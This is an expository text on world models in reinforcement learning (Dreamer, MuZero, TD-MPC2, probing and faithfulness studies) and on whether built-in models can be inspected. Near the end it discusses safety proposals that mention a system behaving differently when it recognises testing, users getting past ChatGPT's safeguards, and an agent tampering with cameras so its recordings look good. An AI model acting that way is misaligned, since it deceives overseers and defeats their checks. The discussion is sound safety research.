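The critic is important in DreamerV3 because it accounts for rewards beyond the 16 steps the model predicts. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.997, a reward 300 steps away still counts for about 0.4 of its value, and 16 steps of prediction alone would miss it. In tasks where rewards are hard to predict, the critic also learns from real sequences in the replay buffer, with a lower weight.

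The actor's update is essentially the policy gradient from the previous section with a bonus for randomness, but the return comes from an imagined rollout. Dreamer therefore applies a model-free learning rule to predicted experience, much as Dyna applies the Q-learning rule to hypothetical steps.

Dreamer acts in the real environment "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues put it. Its encoder and sequence model track the current latent state, and the agent samples an action from the actor. After training, deleting the dynamics predictor, the reward head and the decoder would not change the agent's behavior. The same is true of the latent predictor in MR.Q, which the previous section counted as model-free. Dreamer is model-based because its actor learns from predicted transitions, unlike MR.Q's policy.

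This matters when rewards change. If PlaNet's reward head learns that a reward has moved, the next plan can account for it. Dreamer's actor still has the policy it learned under the old reward, and it needs further training in imagination before its behavior changes.

### From Dreamer to Dreamer 4

The first three versions of Dreamer share this design. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the first drew z from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and DreamerV2 replaced this with a set of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. Like M's mixture of curves, categorical variables can represent distinct alternatives. DreamerV3 can handle more than 150 tasks with one configuration. Rewards differ enormously in size across these tasks, so DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the symlog function, sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), before learning to predict them. Symlog turns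 1,000 into 6.9 and leaves numbers close to zero almost unchanged.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which still trains in imagination but replaces the RSSM with much larger networks. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters compresses each video frame into a set of vectors, and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters predicts the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions. In Minecraft, the dynamics model can use 192 earlier frames. The tokenizer learns by reconstructing frames, while the dynamics model learns by denoising, which means recovering the next frame's vectors from a corrupted version.

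Unlike the actor in DreamerV3, which collects new experience as it learns, Dreamer 4's policy for Minecraft learned entirely from recorded play and imagined rollouts. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without access to the game during training. Ablations, which remove parts of the system to test what each contributes, suggest that the world model helped in two ways. Training in imagination gave better results than only imitating the recorded actions. Imitation also worked better when the policy took its inputs from the world model than when it took them from Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model, or learned its own from scratch. This second benefit resembles what M did for the racing agent.

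Other researchers have removed the decoder, because reconstructing every pixel forces the latent state to record details that may be irrelevant to the task, such as the texture of a wall. *MuDreamer* trains without reconstruction. Two variants of DreamerV3 from 2026 replace reconstruction with losses on embeddings, the vectors that the encoder computes from observations. NE-Dreamer predicts the embedding of the next observation, while R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the embedding of the current one. Both add a term that keeps different parts of the embedding from carrying the same information, which prevents the encoder from mapping every observation to the same vector.

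*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared the two variants with DreamerV3 in agents that explored without a task before being given one. DreamerV3 generally did better when the agents first attempted the task, although R2-Dreamer transferred well to new tasks when the input was joint positions instead of images. The three systems also differ in their auxiliary predictors and loss scales, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the decoder.

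### MuZero

AlphaZero searches through possible moves with the rules of the game as its model. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, does a similar search but has to learn the model. It consists of three functions, all neural networks:

- The representation function takes recent observations and outputs a latent state, s₀.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state.
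- The prediction function takes a latent state and outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (the expected return).

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current situation as s₀ and builds a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts at s₀ and follows actions down the tree, favouring those with a high estimated value, a high probability under the policy, or few previous visits. At the edge of the tree, the dynamics function computes one new latent state and the prediction function evaluates it. The search then uses this evaluation to update the estimates for every action along the path. MuZero makes 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, then favours the action with the most visits.

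MuZero's search excludes illegal moves only in the actual position. Deeper in the tree, it has no access to the rules, and the dynamics function computes a next state for any move, legal or not. The policy has to learn to give illegal moves a low probability.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and encodes its first position. It applies the dynamics function five times, with the five actions that the agent actually took, and compares its outputs at each step with three targets:

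loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The reward prediction is trained to match the reward the agent received. The value prediction is trained to match the final result of the game or, in Atari, the rewards over the next several steps plus an estimate of what follows. The policy is trained to match the share of visits that the search gave to each action. All three functions train together on the sum of the three prediction errors, plus a standard penalty on large weights. The search therefore uses the model both to choose actions and to produce the policy's training targets.

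The loss does not compare a predicted latent state with the next observation, or even with the latent state that the representation function would compute from that observation. In the four-state environment, the dynamics function could return the same vector for "left" and "right", and every error could still be zero, because L and R have the same reward, value and best action. Researchers use the term "value-equivalent" for a model that is correct in this limited sense.

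The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls MuZero's model "implicit" because it predicts only quantities relevant to planning. In the terms used here, the model is explicit because it has a designated part, the dynamics function. This classification leaves open whether the model's predictions are about the environment in any useful sense.

### TD-MPC2

MuZero's tree search suits games with a limited number of moves. TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent for continuous actions such as motor torques, combines latent prediction with a sampling-based planner similar to PlaNet's. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, describe its five learned parts:

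- Encoder: z = h(s), where s is the observation and h is now a function
- Latent dynamics: z′ = d(z, a)
- Reward: r̂ = R(z, a)
- Terminal value: q̂ = Q(z, a)
- Policy prior: â ~ π(z)

The model has no decoder and is trained with three losses. The first compares the predicted z′ with the encoder's output for the actual next observation. The second compares the predicted reward with the actual one, and the third trains Q with targets much like those of Q-learning. With the first loss alone, the encoder could output a constant, but the agent then couldn't predict different rewards and values for different situations.

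This loss on latent states, which MuZero does not have, gives the module a more definite task, since each prediction has to agree with what the encoder will compute one step later. The loss still doesn't force the module to distinguish everything the agent can see. The encoder could map L and R to the same vector, and the same prediction would then be correct for both "left" and "right". If L and R looked different, a module with a decoder would have to keep them apart to reconstruct the images.

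At decision time, TD-MPC2 considers 512 sequences of three actions each. It starts some of them from the policy prior's suggestions, predicts where each sequence leads, and scores it:

score = r̂₁ + gamma · r̂₂ + gamma² · r̂₃ + gamma³ · q̂

The terminal value q̂ estimates the total reward after the third step. This keeps rollouts short and limits how far errors build up, but much of the score may come from a single learned number that describes no future states. The planner shifts its sampling towards sequences with high scores and repeats the process six times, so choosing one action takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 evaluations of the model. The agent takes only the first action and then plans again. The planner also determines which experience goes into the replay buffer, and so affects what all five parts learn.

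Spieler and Behnke report that TD-MPC2 performs much better with its planner than with its policy network alone, so look-ahead evidently contributes a lot. However, a planner can evaluate combinations of states and actions that never occurred in the data, and choose one because an error in the model or the Q-function gives it too high a value. Ha and Schmidhuber had the same problem in Doom, but in training instead of at decision time.

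Spieler and Behnke's own method, Dream-MPC, lowers the score of an action sequence when several Q-networks give different estimates of its value. Because the model is a neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the score, and adjust the actions accordingly. Dream-MPC takes five sequences from the policy and adjusts each once, which requires 15 evaluations of the model instead of 9,216. Spieler and Behnke also added their planner to Dreamer. Dreamer's model can therefore support planning, but its designers chose to have the agent act without look-ahead.

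### Observational dropout

Every network module described so far has a loss that requires it to predict something, even if only rewards and values. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, removed that requirement. They gave the agent a separate network that, like a world model, takes an observation and an action and outputs a vector in the same format as an observation. They optimized this network and the policy together purely to increase the return, without training the network to match the next observation.

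With nothing more than this, the agent could ignore the extra network and act on what it sees. Freeman, Metz and Ha therefore hid most of the observations, a technique they call observational dropout. At each step, the policy receives the following input:

- with probability p, the real observation
- otherwise, the network's output, computed from the policy's previous input and the action it took

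If p is 0.1, an average of nine hidden observations separate one real observation from the next. The network has to fill this gap by feeding its own outputs back into itself, as in a rollout. If those outputs tell the policy nothing useful about what is happening, it acts without that information for most of the episode and earns a lower return. Training therefore favors agents that develop something like a forward model, although nobody has specified what the model should predict.

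Training pushes the network to be accurate only where accuracy helps the policy. In the four-state environment, the network could output the view from R after the agent has gone left, and the agent would still go forward and collect the reward. The agent uses the network only to fill in the present observation, not to look ahead or compare possible actions.

The design falls between a model-based agent and an ordinary model-free one. It has a separate module for a model, so researchers know where to look for one, but reward alone determines what the module learns, as it does for the whole network of a model-free agent.

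The table below compares the designs.

| Design | What the module takes in | What it outputs | What trains it | When it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | State, action | Next state, reward | Recording real transitions (no loss) | Training |
| "World Models" | Frame; compressed frame z, action, hidden state h | Distribution over the next z; in Doom, also whether the agent dies | Reconstruction of frames; probability of the actual next z | Training in Doom; in the racing game, only as a source of inputs for the controller |
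| PlaNet | Latent state (h, z), action; observation when available | Next latent state, reward, reconstructed image | Reconstruction, reward error, gap between prior and posterior | Decision time |
| DreamerV3 | As PlaNet | As PlaNet, plus whether the episode continues | As PlaNet, plus error on whether the episode continues | Training |
| Dreamer 4 | Earlier frames, actions | Compressed next frame | Reconstruction for the tokenizer; denoising for the dynamics model | Training |
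| MuZero | Latent state, action | Next latent state, reward; from these, policy and value | Errors in reward, value and policy | Both |
| TD-MPC2 | Latent state, action | Next latent state, reward; from these, a terminal value | Errors in next latent state, reward and value | Decision time; planned actions also supply the training data |
| Observational dropout | Previous real or generated observation, action | A substitute for the present observation | Return only | Both, whenever an observation is hidden |

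## Whether a built-in model can be read

A model module gives an inspector a definite component to examine, and anyone can feed it a state and an action and record the output. An explicit model can still fail to be inspectable, because its output is usually a latent state. Even a prediction that a person can read may be wrong, or may have no bearing on what the agent does. Four tests separate these cases:

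- Can a person recover known facts, such as the position of a ball, from the latent state?
- Are the predictions right for actions the agent would not take?
- Do the predictions stay right over a long rollout?
- Does the policy rely on the predictions?

### Value equivalence

MuZero's loss never compares a predicted latent state with the environment. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows what such a loss requires of a model.

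Their definition uses the Bellman update, a single step in calculating how good a policy is. Let v be any function that gives each state a number. For a policy π, the update at state s is:

T v(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [r(s, a) + gamma · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The result is the expected reward on this step under the policy, plus the discounted average of v over the possible next states. Repeating the update from any starting v eventually gives the policy's true values, the expected returns from each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets.

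In the four-state environment, suppose a false transition table swaps the true outcomes at S, so that "left" leads to R and "right" leads to L. The true value function v is 1 at both L and R, so for the policy that always goes left, the update at S is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under either table. The tables agree at every other state, so they are value equivalent for that policy and v. If we add a function that is 1 at L and 0 everywhere else, they are no longer value equivalent, because for that function the true table gives 0.9 at S and the false one gives 0.

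As policies and functions are added, fewer models qualify. With four states and two actions in each, a transition table has 24 free numbers (eight rows of four probabilities, each row adding up to 1). If the policies cover both actions, Grimm and colleagues' bound on the number left undetermined is 24 with one function, 16 with two independent functions, 8 with three and 0 with four, at which point only the true table qualifies. If the only policy always goes left, no number of functions will constrain what the model predicts for "right".

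Planning well requires much less than the true table. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give each policy its true values. Many false models, including the table with L and R swapped, meet this condition for every possible policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. More generally, if part of the state never affects any policy's value, such as clouds drifting behind a video game, the model can give it any dynamics.

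Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper bound on the model's error in this sense. MuZero's loss does not correct mistakes that leave rewards, values and policies unchanged, so its model can be wrong about everything else.

A good reason to design a model this way is that a network of limited size can't capture everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that the same network could have represented. But someone who decoded the swapped model to find out where the agent is going would wrongly conclude that "left" leads to R, even though this error doesn't hurt the agent's performance. The error would show up if the agent had a second goal that distinguished L from R.

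### How accurate MuZero's model is

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined the models that trained agents had learned. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Starting from states the agents visited, they ran the same sequence of actions in the real environment and in the learned model, then compared the discounted sums of rewards. This tests only the predicted rewards, so a model could pass even if its latent states correspond to nothing in the environment.

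On the agents' own behaviour, the models' errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. These are the same numbers of steps that the models predict in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policies that had collected their training data.

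He and colleagues then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, including better ones that a planner would have needed to recognise. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

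These errors limit planning. MuZero normally guides its search with its policy network's probabilities, called the policy prior. He et al. replaced the prior with equal probabilities and the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With the prior restored, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

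The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues confirmed this in Cart Pole, where the model's errors on the action sequences considered were smaller when the prior guided the search.

The complete failures are partly due to a harsh test, in which the random rollouts could run for 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, far longer than those used in training. The ranking of short action sequences doesn't have this problem, and its result is more worrying for oversight. An overseer will often want to know what would happen if the agent did something unusual, and MuZero's model is least reliable in those cases. He and colleagues limit their conclusions to MuZero and suggest that a model trained to reconstruct observations might generalise better, because it would have more information to learn from.

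### Reading the state from IRIS and DIAMOND

The model-based agents IRIS and DIAMOND each have a module that predicts images. IRIS compresses each Atari frame into 16 tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from a corrupted image. A person can watch either module's predictions but can't tell from the images how the module produced them.

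Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, looked for familiar quantities inside both modules with probes. A probe is a small classifier (or, for numbers, a regression) trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. Zhang used 10,000 frames from each of two games, Breakout and Pong, and took the correct answers from the Atari's memory. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The results for linear probes on Breakout were:

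| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score straight from the pixels, so the near-perfect figures for them are not evidence about the modules. The ball's figures are more informative, because the probe cannot read its position from the pixels but can read it fairly easily from both modules, at least horizontally. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, the ball's figures were 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

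Baselines matter in other studies too. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) used probes to test how much of a maze's layout various recurrent models retained. For walls, always giving the same answer was right about 80% of the time. In the larger mazes, probes of the models barely outperformed a probe that saw only the current image.

Zhang's probes mostly recover a state representation, not a transition function. Probes on the part of IRIS that compresses single frames score 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the ten-layer transformer, which makes the predictions, score only slightly higher, at 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer specialises in change over time, and notes that probes on single frames can't fully test this.

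Zhang also intervened on IRIS by moving its activations along the direction a probe had found for the ball or paddle. This changed the module's predictions, and larger moves changed them more, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhang concludes that the module uses these representations. The evidence for that is weaker than the correlation suggests, because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Large enough changes in almost any direction might disrupt a network's output, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured effects only on the module's predictions, so the interventions can't establish whether the policy depends on those predictions.

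### Accuracy over long rollouts

Decoding a world model's predicted latent states into images can make errors in a rollout visible. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) describes a test in which DreamerV2's world model received 15 frames and then predicted the next 35 without seeing any more. In the decoded images, objects lost their shape and changed colour. The images alone don't show whether such errors affect the agent's decisions.

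Measuring such errors more generally requires a definition of a good latent model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the environment must have different latent states. Taking an action and then encoding the result must also give the same latent state as encoding first and then predicting the effect of the action:

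encode(next state) = predict(encode(state), action)

A module that gives L and R the same vector fails the first condition, however well it supports planning. Faithfulness is therefore a much stricter requirement than value equivalence.

To check the second condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider let each model run on its own outputs and calculated R² between the predicted latent states and those that the encoder inferred from the real observations. A faithful model scores 100% at any length. They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a newer model that learns to predict latent states without any reward and then chooses actions by planning. On their version of CartPole, in which the agent must first swing the pole upright, the scores were:

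| Agent | Physical state as input, 10 steps | Physical state as input, 30 steps | Images as input, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

Across the three simple control tasks in the study, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from images even when their rollouts were poor. On CartPole, LeWM's rollouts from images were much more accurate, but its average reward fell from 757 with physical states to 151 with images. The table covers only 30 steps, and swinging the pole up takes longer than that, so a planner that depends entirely on its model needs accuracy over a longer period.

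The latent states contained most of the relevant facts. Probes recovered positions with 0–7% of the error of a control trained on shuffled answers, and velocities with 3–22%, so missing information can't account for all the low rollout scores. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also built an artificial case in which the latent state was the true physical state and only the transitions contained noise. As the noise increased, decoding stayed perfect while the rollouts and the reward got worse. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model predicts the next state correctly.

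The action sequences in these tests came from a random policy, so the scores combine errors due to sequence length with errors about actions the trained agents would rarely take. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that success at a task implies an accurate model. They don't claim that all latent models fail this way.

### Designs without a decoder

Designs without a decoder, such as R2-Dreamer, have no built-in way to display a prediction. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2-Dreamer* that a reconstruction loss depends mostly on large areas of the image, so a model can reduce it while neglecting a small object the task depends on. R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on standard control tasks, trained 1.59 times faster, and did substantially better on tasks where the important objects were tiny. Zenke Lab's *New paper*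 (2026) introduces another variant, Dreamer-CDP, which predicts compact internal representations instead of images, and reports that it closes the performance gap seen in earlier designs of this kind.

Removing the decoder makes a model less convenient to inspect, but this matters less than it seems, because a decoder can leave small objects out of the pictures it produces. Researchers can also train a separate decoder or probe on the finished model, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did with TD-MPC2 and LeWM. This can recover only the information that training preserved, and training without a reconstruction loss doesn't require the latent state to keep information the agent doesn't need.

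### Whether the policy relies on the model

Whether a built-in model can be read depends partly on the agent's design. PlaNet chooses actions directly from its predictions, while DreamerV3's predictions influenced its policy only during training and may no longer match that policy.

MuZero is a less clear case. Jinke He and colleagues found that planning performed substantially better than the policy network alone throughout training, but some of that improvement may come from the value network. They also discuss an earlier study by Hamrick and colleagues, in which planning after training made little difference in most environments, even with large searches. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that the model mainly helps by giving MuZero a more powerful way to represent values and policies, much as extra layers would. If so, it would be a mistake to read the model's rollouts as forecasts that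 the agent is weighing up.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits, small parts of the network that are enough to produce a given behaviour. They found circuits that kept the agent's full performance on the task with as little as 0.16% of the parameters. These circuits appeared early in training. Using them to guide changes to the network, the researchers altered the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of attempts on average.

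This is stronger evidence of reliance than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the agent and observed what it did. But it concerns how the agent stores and uses what it has seen, and doesn't turn a prediction about the future into known terms. The circuits are also tiny, so most of what a world model contains may have no role in a particular behaviour. If so, someone who decoded the whole module would still have to find out which parts mattered.

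### Models written as program code

A model module can also be a program instead of a neural network. In WorldCoder, an agent described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes the transition function in Python. The agent compares the program's output with what happens in the environment and revises the program until they match. The simulation then runs as ordinary code. For the four-state environment, the program could contain a line such as "if the state is S and the action is left, return L", which anyone who can read Python can check.

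*Code World Model* (2026) calls models of this kind inspectable, testable and revisable. It also distinguishes them from a language model that Meta's research laboratory FAIR trained on records of running programs. That model predicts what code will do, but its knowledge is stored in network weights, which are no easier to read than any other network's.

Predictions are also easy to check when the model is executable code. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a system for Atari games that writes a single program to predict how objects move. After a chosen number of steps, the system draws the predicted scene and compares it pixel by pixel with the real game. An inspector can read the program, run it for an action the agent would never take, and measure its error over a long rollout.

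A world model written as readable code can still be wrong. Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs for board games and checked the programs against transitions from random play before a planner used them. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concluded that passing this check doesn't make a model good enough to play with. One problem is that the program may lack a rare rule. Random chess games seldom reach a position where castling is legal, so a program without castling could get nearly every random transition right and still misjudge positions that matter between good players. The check uses random games because they are easy to generate, but a planner searches for unusual situations.

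World models written as code are also hard to scale. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes them as verifiable and reusable but tied to one environment each, while learned networks capture more detail and are harder to verify. Code also needs named objects and states. A board game supplies them, but a robot with a camera needs another component, usually a neural network, to turn images into objects. A long program full of exceptions can also be hard to follow, even though each line is readable.

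### What overseers want a readable model for

Two AI safety proposals give world models a central role, but in different places. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in highly capable or safety-critical systems. Testers may miss a serious failure, and a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. They note, for example, that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

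Their alternative has three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the outside world. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model has to cover every possible effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many outcomes.

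This world model belongs to the verifier. People need to understand and trust it, but the agent doesn't have to contain or use it, and could in principle be model-free. The verifier still needs some way to determine what the agent might do, for example by checking each proposed action before the agent takes it. A readable model inside the agent might help, but the definition doesn't require one.

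An agent's own model would often be a poor substitute for the verifier's. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for moving boxes but not penalized for knocking people over. If people never affect its reward, a value-equivalent model can leave them out. A verifier that relied on this model could certify a plan that injures someone without making any error in its proof.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a system whose internal model is a network trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will record. The system searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the recordings look fine whatever is really happening. The network may have information about the tampering, because this helps it predict the recordings, but the predicted images won't show it. They study how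 to train the network to report such facts.

The system in this example has an explicit world model, and its predictions are images that anyone can look at. The model is still not inspectable in the way that matters, because the important fact is in its latent state, not in the images. Ordinary probes help only partly, because they need examples with correct answers, and people can supply those only for facts they can check. A probe trained on cases where the cameras work might learn to report what the cameras show, and it would then fail in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues.

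In a talk summary that Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano argues that eliciting what a model knows would solve much of the problem of deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in the easier cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows. His example is a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame. Even this can be hard with current models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found velocities much harder to recover than positions when models learned from images.

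### Whether a model module would be enough

Even a module whose predictions were all readable and correct would not solve the problem of inspecting an agent, because a transition function describes the consequences of each action but leaves out the agent's goals. Two agents in the four-state environment could have identical transition tables while one tries to reach L and the other tries to reach R. Someone reading the tables could learn where "left" leads, but not which agent will choose it.

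Many modules also predict rewards, which helps with reading them, but a separate policy can select actions that serve a different goal. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* reports an example from DreamerV3-type agents that learned several tasks in sequence. The world model retained what it had learned about earlier tasks, but the actor stopped performing them. Someone who inspected only the model would have expected the agent to still be able to perform those tasks. The work comes from a single independent author and used small tasks, but the result is plausible because nothing in Dreamer's design forces the actor to stay consistent with everything its model has learned.

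The policy can also contain knowledge that the module lacks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest this as one explanation for why some agents earn high rewards despite poor rollouts. The agents' policy and value networks may encode predictive information that compensates for the module's errors. Alternatively, the policy may have learned shortcuts that work for the task without an accurate model. High reward alone isn't enough to tell which is true, and in either case the module doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour.

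How much a readable built-in model would reveal depends on how much of the agent's decision is made outside it. PlaNet comes closest to deciding entirely within its model because it has no policy network, but an inspector would still have to decode its latent states and check its predictions for the unusual plans that its search considers. With DreamerV3, the inspector would also have to examine the actor, a policy network like those of model-free agents.

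## How model-free and model-based agents compare in tests

Claims that one kind of agent learns better than the other often run together four separate measures:

- Return per environment step, also called sample efficiency, is the return an agent achieves after a fixed amount of real experience.
- Final return is the level at which the agent stops improving, however much experience that takes.
- Computing time covers both the hours of training and the milliseconds needed to choose an action.
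- Transfer is the return on a task that differs from the one the agent trained on.

A design can do better on one measure and worse on another. Dyna took 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, which helped it find the shortest path with much less experience but added 100 updates to each real step. It's also easy to mistake return per step for final return. If a test stops every agent after a million steps, the agent with the highest return at that point may not be the one that would eventually reach the highest return.

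### The old rule of thumb

For a long time, the usual summary was that model-based agents need less data but model-free agents reach higher final performance. A model lets an agent learn from predicted steps as well as real ones, so it learns more from each real step. But errors in the model also affect the policy that relies on it and can limit its performance, while a policy trained only on real transitions doesn't have this limit.

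By 2019, the claim that model-based agents need less data was already in doubt. Van Hasselt and colleagues had Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, do more replay updates for each real step. With the same small amount of Atari experience, Rainbow outperformed SimPLe, a model-based agent designed to need little data. Part of the supposed advantage of models came from comparing them with model-free agents that made poor use of their replay buffers.

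Theorists were studying the same question, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, considered environments in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus noise:

s′ = As + Ba + noise

Tu and Recht compared the two approaches on problems with linear dynamics and a cost at each step that is quadratic in the state and action. A model-based learner can estimate the dynamics matrices A and B by regression and then calculate a policy from them. They proved that, with large samples, a standard model-free method for evaluating a fixed policy can need more data than the model-based approach, by at least a factor of the number of state dimensions. In a family of simple problems where the task is to find a good policy, policy gradients do worse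 still, by several factors of the state and action dimensions. An intuitive reason is that a transition in a ten-dimensional environment gives ten numbers to learn the dynamics from, but only one reward. The results require the dynamics to be linear and the model-based learner to assume that they are.

Sun and colleagues proved a much larger gap in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*. In their examples, the state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few others. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with episode length for any model-free algorithm, but only polynomially for a model-based algorithm that starts with a set of candidate models including the correct one. This result relies on their strict definition of "model-free", which excludes DQN because DQN reads the screen directly.

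Jin and colleagues showed that Q-learning, which is model-free, can nearly match the best guarantee possible for any algorithm, including model-based ones. They gave Q-learning a bonus for actions it had rarely tried, and bounded its regret, the total reward it loses by not acting optimally from the start. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is √(H³SAT). No algorithm can guarantee better than √(H²SAT), which is smaller by a factor of √H, or 10 for episodes of 100 steps. This result assumes a table with an entry for every state and action.

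Deep reinforcement learning agents meet none of these sets of assumptions. The theorems suggest that a model helps most when its designer knows something about the form of the dynamics and a model-free learner can't use that knowledge. If the learner has only a large table to fill in, a model saves little data.

### MR.Q

A model might help an agent mainly because learning to predict improves the network's representation of the state. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, an agent designed to test this idea. One encoder turns the observation into a latent state. A second encoder combines the latent state with an action into another vector, and a linear layer uses that vector to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends.

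The policy takes the latent state as input, and the critics take the combined vector. Both learn from real transitions in a replay buffer, and their losses don't change the encoders. To train the encoders, MR.Q runs the predictor over five consecutive recorded actions, feeding each prediction into the next step, and adds up the errors. MR.Q uses this short rollout only to measure prediction error, so it still counts as model-free.

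The mathematical argument for this design starts with a simplified agent whose Q-value is a linear function of the combined vector z, so that Q = z · w. A model-free learner can find the weights w with an update much like Q-learning's. A model-based learner can instead fit a linear reward predictor, w_r, and a linear transition matrix, W, to the same vectors, then add up the predicted future rewards:

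w = w_r + gamma · W w_r + gamma² · W² w_r + …

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that both learners reach the same w. With fixed vectors, the model therefore gives no better values than the model-free update, and both learners make the same mistakes if the vectors omit something important. They also prove that the error in the Q-values is at most 1/(1 − gamma) times the largest weighted sum of the errors in predicting the reward and the next vector. At MR.Q's gamma of 0.99, that factor is 100, so the guarantee is loose, but it explains why vectors that are good for prediction should also be good for estimating returns.

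Unlike the theory, the finished MR.Q agent uses non-linear critics, and it predicts the next latent state without the next action so that its targets don't change with the policy. Reversing these changes lowered its score on a set of walking and running tasks by 1.47, nearly the whole score, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of TD3, an older model-free algorithm. Removing only the predictive losses lowered the score by 0.56 on the same tasks and by 0.78 on Atari, where 1 is human performance. Learning to predict therefore helps the agent, even though it doesn't plan ahead.

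### Results on 118 environments

Fujimoto and colleagues ran MR.Q on four benchmarks with a single set of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training). The benchmarks included Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, which contain simulated robots with continuous actions.

| Benchmark | Environments | Agent steps in each | Highest score | MR.Q's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 5 | 1 million | TD7, a specialised model-free agent | Slightly behind TD7 |
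| Control Suite, physical state as input | 28 | 500,000 | MR.Q | First |
| Control Suite, images as input | 28 | 500,000 | MR.Q | First |
| Atari | 57 | 2.5 million | DreamerV3 | Behind DreamerV3, ahead of PPO, DQN and Rainbow |

The model-based agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 did worse than MR.Q on all three sets of robot tasks. DreamerV3 scored below TD3 on Gym and failed to learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks at all. DreamerV3 won on Atari, where TD-MPC2 was not tested, but it had about 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q. The comparison doesn't show whether its lead came from its model, the size of its networks, or both.

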